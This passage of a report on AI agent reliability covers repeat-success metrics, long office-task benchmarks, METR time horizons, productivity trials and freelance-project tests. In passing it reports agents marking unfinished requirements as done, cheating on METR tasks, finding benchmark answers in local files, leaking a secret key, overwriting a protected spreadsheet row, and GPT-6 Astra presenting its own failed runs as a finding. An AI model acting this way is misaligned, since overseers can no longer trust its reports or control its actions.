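Pass rates can also hide the size of an error. In *CausalDS* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 45 tasks ten times. On tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, its pass@k and pass^k were close together and barely changed as k rose. But on tasks that asked for a numerical estimate, the worst of several attempts typically had an error about ten times as large as the best. The same was true of the two other models tested.

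An agent's average score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks change. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks that agents had already attempted. Results tended to get worse on tasks that had passed the first time and better on tasks that had failed, so the average hardly changed. On 87 tasks with five repeats, 24 tasks passed at least once, but only 12 passed every time. A manager who picks jobs for an agent because it did them well once should therefore expect somewhat worse results the next time.

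### Results for newer models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) has the most detailed results for models released since the middle of 2026. Each agent attempted 507 office tasks 20 times each, in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and insurance claims. The grader checks the final state of the records and fails any attempt that makes a wrong or unnecessary change. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times (pass^20). For Kimi K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

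Twenty successes in a row is a demanding standard. The chance of repeating a single success is m + v/m, where m is the average success rate and v is the variance of the success rate between tasks. The standard errors that Li and colleagues publish make it possible to estimate v:

| Model | Average success rate | Estimated chance of repeating a success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 94% |
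| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 74% |

GPT-5.4 succeeds more often than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra is more likely to repeat a success. Astra ranks fifth by average success rate and second by pass^20. A company that tries an agent on each recurring job and hands over only the jobs the agent did well might therefore prefer Astra. The estimates of repeat success may be slightly too low for all the models, because an AI model plays the customer and its replies can differ between runs.

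Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) also found in *APIFlow-Bench* that models differ more in how consistently they succeed than in whether they ever succeed. Their tasks require an agent to get information or make changes through other programs' interfaces. Across 19 models with five attempts per task, the best and worst models were seven points apart on pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) and 44 points apart on pass^5 (success on all five). The strongest models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower on pass^5 than on pass^1, the success rate for a single attempt.

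On harder coding tasks, even the leading agents are much less repeatable. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested them on engineering work in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 got full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only nine. GPT-6 Astra got full credit at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15. Claude Fable 5.1's results varied most between runs of the same task, yet its overall score was the most stable because better results on some tasks offset worse results on others. A developer could publish that score with a very small error margin, but it would still be little help in predicting how the agent would do on any particular job.

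Repeatability also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, labels its tasks "go", "divert" or "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the "go" tasks than on the "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. GLM-5.3-Flash was perfectly consistent on the 18 "divert" tasks, but only because it failed all three attempts at every one.

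### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues say that current agents still need separate measures of reliability because they are too far from 100% accuracy. They accept that these measures would be redundant for an agent that always succeeded, since it would also be perfectly consistent.

How narrowly a single-run score limits the possible values of pass^5, the average chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task, depends on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, so its pass^5 there must be at least about 97%, and repeated runs would add little information. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so its pass^5 there could be anywhere from 6.5% to 57.9%.

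The evidence on whether better models are more consistent is mixed. The small losses among the strongest models in *APIFlow-Bench* suggest that they are, and the four most accurate agents in Princeton's tracker also have the highest outcome consistency. But Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to approach a task. Part of that finding may come from small models failing the same tasks every time, which their metric counts as consistent. That explanation fits the results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra less well, because the model with the lower average was more likely to repeat its successes. Better models seem to be more repeatable in general, but a user can't reliably tell from average scores which of two good models is more repeatable.

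### When varied behaviour is useful

Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. Doing the same steps in a different order is harmless in many jobs, though it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

Variation between attempts can even help with unattended work if software can identify a good result. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* points out that a user who can check several attempts would favour Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would favour GPT-6 Astra. A company could run Opus 5.5 five times overnight and keep a version that passes its tests. The gain depends on how good those tests are, because each extra attempt is another chance for a bad solution to pass.

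The attempts must also have no lasting effects. Benchmarks reset the machine or the database between runs. A company can discard four unused versions of a code change, but it can't take back four sets of invoices it has already sent. Pass@k is of little help for jobs that send money or messages, because even the first attempt has lasting effects.

### How far these results can be trusted

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do, and that they used only one harness for each. With 26 tasks in τ-bench, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues ran three models in four τ-bench harnesses, the choice of harness changed a model's average score by up to 0.267 and sometimes changed which model was best, although they used only 15 tasks per combination. Consistency might also vary between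 harnesses.

Rabanser and colleagues turned off random token choice in the models that allowed it, so agents using those models may be less consistent at their usual settings. They also had to repair their GAIA harness after finding that agents could reach the correct answers in a local file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

The newer studies strengthen the general finding because they show large differences between single and repeated success across different tasks and models. But they mostly repeat a task from the same starting point, whereas a monthly billing job involves new customers, changed prices and perhaps last month's mistakes still in the database. An agent that passes the same test 20 times may still fail when the data changes. To find out, the company would need to test it on several past months of invoices, running each month more than once.

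## Do scores hold up on longer and messier work?

Running the same small task many times shows whether an agent is consistent, but much office work is longer and messier. The information is scattered across several programs, and someone may change the instructions halfway through. Several benchmarks from 2026 recreate these conditions, and agents score far lower on them than on the older tests.

### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

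XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) released OSWorld 2.0 in June. Its median task takes a person about an hour and a half, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. Many of its 108 tasks involve imitation websites, such as an email service, a bank and a team chat. Trained annotators wrote most of the tasks after learning the software and reading about how people use it at work. Two other people then completed each task to confirm that it was possible.

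Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, at a cost of about $72 per task. OSWorld 2.0 also awards partial credit, based on an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on that measure. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks, with a partial score of 49.5%.

Task length explains only part of the fall in scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. The exact rates are uncertain because each group contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks. But even on the shorter tasks, the agents scored far below the roughly 80% they score on the original benchmark.

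Some tasks are easy for people and hard for agents. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, meaning that five models averaged a partial score below 0.3. Only 11% were easy for them, with an average above 0.7. On one travel website, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person can easily close it, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

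### Filing an expense claim

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to file an employee's travel expenses. A PDF guide explains which account code to use for each kind of expense and which documents to attach. The receipts and e-tickets are in the employee's email, the charges are in a bank account, and some personal details are only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email changes what it needs to do. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so the agent should ask the user before submitting the claim. An AI model plays the user and answers only from facts the designers gave it.

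Agents could do many of the individual steps, such as reading the rules for account codes, comparing the receipts with the bank charges and submitting the claim. But a submitted claim could still have wrong fields or missing documents. Opus 4.7 kept track of much of the evidence through the long process but got details of the daily allowance and the attachments wrong.

XLANG Lab found similar failures in other tasks. Agents dropped constraints stated plainly in the instructions, such as a file format or a naming rule. They also missed updates. In a purchasing task, the agent often kept to its original plan after chat messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 overlooked one colleague's approval, and GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet.

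Other agents guessed when they should have asked for information. In a visa-related task, weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without requesting the missing financial evidence. Agents also skipped checks and spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask, so it would have to leave the claim unsubmitted and write down its question. But only six of the 108 tasks specifically test whether the agent asks the user, so most of the failures must have other causes.

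An agent can also do damage while completing a task. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB free and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, which left the disk full. A person watching would probably have stopped both agents.

### SWE-CoWork and simulated colleagues

A team led by Xinping Lei published a similar test for coding, SWE-CoWork, in November. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 101 assignments, each from a different code repository. The agent works in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who each know some of the requirements and sometimes contradict one another. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

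Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. Agents also marked requirements as done that weren't, and 31% of the requirements they marked as done failed their tests. This is a serious problem for a manager who reads the agent's summary in the morning instead of checking the code.

Missing information was only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model all the requirements at the start, the models' test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but they did not complete a larger share of the assignments.

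*CoworkerBench* (2026), a separate test in which agents do a day's work in a small organization, warns that AI-played coworkers may be more patient or cooperative than people. That would make the scores too high. But it also includes only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which makes the scores lower than they would be on a random sample of office work.

Agents also do worse when they have several jobs at once. According to Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, the completion rate of leading computer-use agents fell from 16.7% to 8.7% when they had to handle many tasks together. This problem affects an agent that looks after a shared inbox, but not one that gets a single ticket a night.

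### Partial and complete credit

Other benchmarks also have large gaps between partial and complete credit. Faisal reports results from Stripe Evals too, in which agents connect software to the payment company Stripe. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. In *ClawMark*, which simulates office work over several days, the strongest model had a weighted score of 75.8 out of 100, but the best rate of full completion was 20.0%.

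Some gap is inevitable when a task has many requirements. If an agent meets each of n requirements with probability s, and the requirements are independent, then:

average partial credit = s

chance of completing the task = sⁿ

An agent that meets 90% of requirements would complete 35% of tasks that have ten requirements and only 6% of those that have 27.

Real requirements aren't independent. With 27 independent checkpoints and a partial score of 54.8%, Opus 4.8 would complete about one OSWorld 2.0 task in ten million. It completed one in five, because an agent that understands a task usually meets many of its requirements together. If P is the partial score and C the completion rate, the number of independent requirements that would produce the observed gap is k = ln C / ln P:

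| Benchmark | Partial score | Fully completed | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 2.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 2.9 |
| Stripe Evals, all runs | 78.1% | 29.4% | 5.0 |
| SWE-CoWork, two best models | about 63% | under 8% | about 5.5 or more |
| *ClawMark*, best scores | 75.8% | 20.0% | 5.8 |

The values of k are only a rough summary, because the benchmarks award partial credit differently and *ClawMark*'s two scores may come from different models. They also can't reliably predict what happens when an agent improves. In SWE-CoWork, raising the partial score from 63% to 79% with k at 5.5 should have raised the completion rate to about 27%, but the rate did not rise at all. The additional passes turned bad results into nearly finished ones, probably because nearly every assignment included at least one requirement that the agents could not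 meet even when they knew about it.

A high partial score doesn't guarantee a high completion rate. If each task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that fails a task loses at least 1/27 of the credit for it. The completion rate must therefore be at least 1 − 27(1 − P), where P is the average partial score. The completion rate could be as low as 73% with a partial score of 99%, and zero with a partial score of 96%.

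Which measure matters depends on what happens to unfinished work. If an employee will complete the expense claim in the morning, a draft with most of the fields filled in saves time. If the agent submits it overnight, one wrong account code may lead the finance department to send it back. But requiring complete credit can be too strict, since the only missed checkpoint might be a detail nobody at the company cares about.

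The distinction also affects how to read newer results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives OSWorld 2.0 scores of 72.6% for that model and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are more likely to be partial scores than completion rates, because GPT-5.5's partial score was already 49.5% in June, when its completion rate was only 13.0%. If they are completion rates, agents went from failing most of the benchmark to completing most of it within months. With k between 2.6 and 2.9, a partial score of 72.6% would correspond to a completion rate of about 40% to 43%. This estimate is only a guess, because the same method failed badly for SWE-CoWork, but that rate would still be about twice Opus 4.8's.

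### Private company code

One task in Real-SWE, Specific Labs' benchmark of private company code, closely resembles the subscription company's problem. Every invoice is going out without tax, and billing reopens on Monday. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others need a rate for each buyer's address from an outside tax service, and others collect no tax at all. Exempt customers must never be charged tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the agent's code must report the problem and still issue the invoice. After a customer pays, the code must also file the sale with the tax service.

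A patch that calculates the tax correctly but doesn't file the sales would look fine on Monday's invoices but cause trouble when the company does its tax return. Real-SWE's tasks often combine requirements like these, and the agent has to find many of the details in the code and the company's other tools.

Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each of the ten tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its 80 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 31.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.2%.

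If all 80 attempts were independent, the standard error of Fable 5.1's score would be about five percentage points. If each agent always passed or always failed a given task, the eight repeats would add no information and the standard error would be about 15 points. The true standard error is somewhere in between. Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra is only four successful attempts, which is weak evidence that it is the better agent. Specific Labs also chose the tasks itself, and surprisingly low scores attract attention to a startup. The benchmark is stronger evidence that private business code can be hard for agents than it is for a 39% success rate on such code.

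### METR's time horizons

Comparing a few benchmarks gives only a few points on the relationship between task length and success. METR measures this relationship more systematically with time horizons, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Time horizons are measured by how long the tasks take humans, which is usually much longer than they take the agent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those percentages.

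Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data as of October 2026. The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if agents failed at a constant rate, a model explained below.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 0.17 | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 0.19 | 114 min |
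| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 0.10 | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 0.23 | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 0.16 | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min | 0.18 | 336 min |

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratios in the table still apply, Astra's 80% horizon would be roughly four to nine hours.

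METR's horizon estimates are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR (2026) found more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

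The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for people who attempted a task and failed. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's method may understate what agents can do. Their doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic grading. The people METR timed on them were skilled but new to the code. An experienced employee at the subscription company might take one hour to finish a task that would take a new contractor four hours, and the contractor's time is the one to compare with the horizon.

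### A constant rate of failure

An even chance of success is too low for most unattended work, so users need to know how much shorter a task must be for an agent to be reliable. A simple model assumes that the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

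Each additional stretch of length h halves the chance of success. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, set P(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h · log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.8, log₂(1.25) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For p = 0.99, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

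The real 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The ratio is below 0.32 for all six AI systems in the table, with a median of about 0.17. METR's original figures for GPT-5, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, which give a similar ratio of 0.18. Several of the confidence intervals include the model's prediction. It would be odd for all six systems to fall below it by chance, but they attempted the same tasks, so the results aren't fully independent.

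Agents do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified's two-minute tasks. OSWorld 2.0's tasks are about 48 times as long, so a constant failure rate would give a success rate of 0.835^48, or about 0.02%. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them. Data from real work show the same pattern. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. For tasks twice as long, a constant failure rate would give 0.46², or 21%, but OpenAI's estimate was 35%.

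The model goes wrong because it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. If they were, GPT-5 would have about a 50% chance of success on every task of around two hours. Given six attempts at each task, it would succeed every time on only about 2% of them and fail every time on another 2%. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore depend on what the task is rather than on its length.

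A small change to the model brings it much closer to the data. Suppose the agent fails a share u of tasks whatever their length, because they are faulty or need something it can't do, and fails the others at a constant rate. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then:

ln((1 − u)/0.8) / ln((1 − u)/0.5)

With u = 0, this is 0.32. It falls to 0.20 with u = 0.10 and 0.11 with u = 0.15, and these values cover most of the range in the table. The adjusted model is still too simple, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at much more than 15% of the two-hour tasks. But it shows how a modest number of tasks that the agent always fails can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If u is more than 1%, the model has no 99% horizon, because even the shortest tasks would fail too often.

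METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Extending the existing curves gives unreliable answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes, while METR's type of curve implies about three minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed as task length rose from two to 30 minutes. Shortening a half-hour task to five minutes may therefore make it hardly any safer to leave to an agent.

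This affects how a manager might divide up work. If its failure rate were constant, Claude Opus 4.6 would complete a two-hour task 89% of the time. METR's fitted curve gives about 74%, so the risk of failure is more than twice as high. Splitting the task into four half-hour pieces won't help much if the agent fails because it doesn't understand the company's tax rules.

### Harder tests or a harder mix of tasks?

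One objection is that low scores on new benchmarks only show that their designers chose harder tasks. XLANG Lab looked for tasks with hidden information and conflicting evidence, and Specific Labs picked demanding business code. A harder test does not make an 83.5% score on OSWorld-Verified wrong. If the company mostly needs an agent to duplicate slides, the older score is more relevant.

Scores on hard tests are also rising quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, or one work week. By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, considered this forecast much too conservative. According to Faisal, horizons now double about every 3.6 months. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks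 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, although the model sometimes misread subtle instructions.

Progress on real tasks has also been fast. EconoTimes reports that in March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. In October they completed 35% of the longer tasks, a higher rate than they had achieved on the shorter ones in March.

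It is less clear whether the most reliable level of performance is improving as quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

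These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. The benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, and the two kinds of task are very different. Real work may also include more tasks that nobody could complete as written. If more than a fifth of tasks were like this, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. But a manager would still have to deal with whatever the agent did with the impossible requests.

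Improvement is also slower on work that is hard to grade. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. The newest models were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier, but someone still needs to review a borderline design.

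The reply about harder tasks is therefore right that a score on one benchmark can't refute a score on another, but even a few long jobs can change the forecast for a company's work. Suppose that 80 of a company's 100 computer jobs take two minutes and 20 take 1.6 hours, and that Opus 4.8 completes each kind at the same rate as in the matching version of OSWorld. It would complete about 71 jobs, but these would cover only about a quarter of the working hours, because the long jobs, most of which it would fail, account for 92% of the time.

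## What do field studies, paid work and incidents show?

Even the most realistic benchmarks are simulations, but researchers have also timed programmers working on their own projects, given agents jobs that clients once paid freelancers to do, and collected data on how people use coding agents. In most of these studies someone checks the results, so they provide only indirect evidence about unattended work.

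### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real issues to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that issue. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 issues, which took about two hours each.

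When the coin allowed AI, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI is:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. For a task that takes an hour without AI, the programmers expected to need 46 minutes with AI and later believed they had needed 48, but they actually needed 71.

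The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

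These models are long out of date, and the trial never measured unattended work. It is more useful today as a warning about self-reports. If a manager asks staff how much time an agent saves them, they could be wrong about whether it saves any time, as well as how much. The time these programmers spent cleaning up the agent's code also matters, because faults like the ones they removed would remain if nobody reviewed the code.

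### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

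Both of the newer intervals include zero, but METR has a more serious reason to distrust them. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours, fearing that they would be randomly assigned to work without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts two of them to an hour each. AI then saves 18 of the 100 hours. If the programmer submits only the other eight tasks to the trial, and AI makes no difference on those, the measured effect is zero.

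Other programmers declined to take part. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed, but it attributes most of the problem to programmers' higher expectations of AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that a coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Programmers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

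METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than its estimates suggest, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial also recalls withholding important or daunting tasks and large open-ended ones from the study. The 19% slowdown found in that trial may therefore describe tidy, familiar tasks better than the programmers' work as a whole.

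METR has since tried surveys. METR (2026) describes one from May and acknowledges that people have difficulty answering complicated numerical questions accurately, as its first trial had clearly shown.

### Freelance projects and the client's verdict

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is closer to unattended work because the agent has to deliver a finished project without a person helping along the way. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects include architectural plans, product designs, animations, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

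The agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The judges agreed in 94.4% of cases. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

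In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it had mostly succeeded on cheaper jobs. Across all the agents, 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted files. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

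Scores have risen quickly since then. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists the same three models at the top. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current agents may well do better.

Fable 5 first scored 16.1% on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. That score corresponds to 35 passes, and its later score of 15.8% on all 240 projects corresponds to 38, so Fable 5 apparently passed about three of the remaining 22. The statistical uncertainty around the 15.8% score runs from about 12% to 21%.

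Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5%. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project. In July the limit was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, and each agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticized the work and sent it back for revision, because agents tended to overrate their own output. These changes are sensible for agents doing real work, but they make the older scores a poor baseline.

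The index also shows a difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that barely appears on an older benchmark, OSWorld-Verified. Fable 5's rate on the freelance projects was almost twice that of Opus 4.8, but its lead on OSWorld-Verified was only 2.5 points.

Fable 5's automation rate was 15.8%, but it could fail more or less than 84% of the subscription company's tickets. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, which includes most billing code, because their judges could not easily evaluate it in a web browser. They also left out work that requires talking to the client. The pass mark is also high, since a client with little money might accept work that is worse than a professional's. On the other hand, the freelancers supplied briefs with all the necessary information, which real clients often don't provide.

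### Pictures that fool an automated judge

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It tuned the AI judge so that its average verdict on four older systems matched the human one, then had it judge newer models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly.

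One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such errors can arise. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect it. If a company lets one agent approve another's work overnight, the approving agent could miss the same kind of flaw.

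The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons do not suit this kind of work. An agent may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, yet produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours.

### GDPval and the value of a second pair of eyes

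OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came out in the same month as the Remote Labor Index and gave a much more favourable picture. Its tasks were drawn from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and it compared the models' output with that of experts. The best models' output approached the experts' in quality.

The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, whereas their own projects include a lot of design, video and 3D work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expect scores to rise along with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained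 for a high score to mean that an agent could take over a whole profession. For example, an agent might write an excellent report from the files it was given without knowing that the finance department had asked for a different report last week.

Patwardhan and colleagues discuss how models paired with human oversight could make work cheaper and faster. Oversight can make an agent worth using even if it usually fails. Suppose a professional needs H hours to do a job and r hours to check an agent's attempt, and does the whole job by hand if the attempt is no good. If the agent's success rate is w, the expected time is r + (1 − w)H, which is less than H whenever w is greater than r/H.

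The human judges took 11.4 minutes on average per freelance project. For the median project of 11.5 hours, that makes r/H 1.7%, far below Fable 5's 15.8%. The real threshold is higher, because the judges had a professional's finished version to compare with and because the agent isn't free. If every attempt used the full $150 limit, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per accepted project, compared with an average price of $633 for the human work, though its actual spending may be much lower. Still, a company could save a good deal of time by using an agent and reviewing its work, even if sending that work to clients unread would be foolish.

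Epoch AI's tests on its own work led to a similar conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them such a small token budget that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and someone who read only its write-up could easily have believed it.

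However, the 65% excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once agents can do them makes agents look less useful than they are.

### Agent-written code in everyday use

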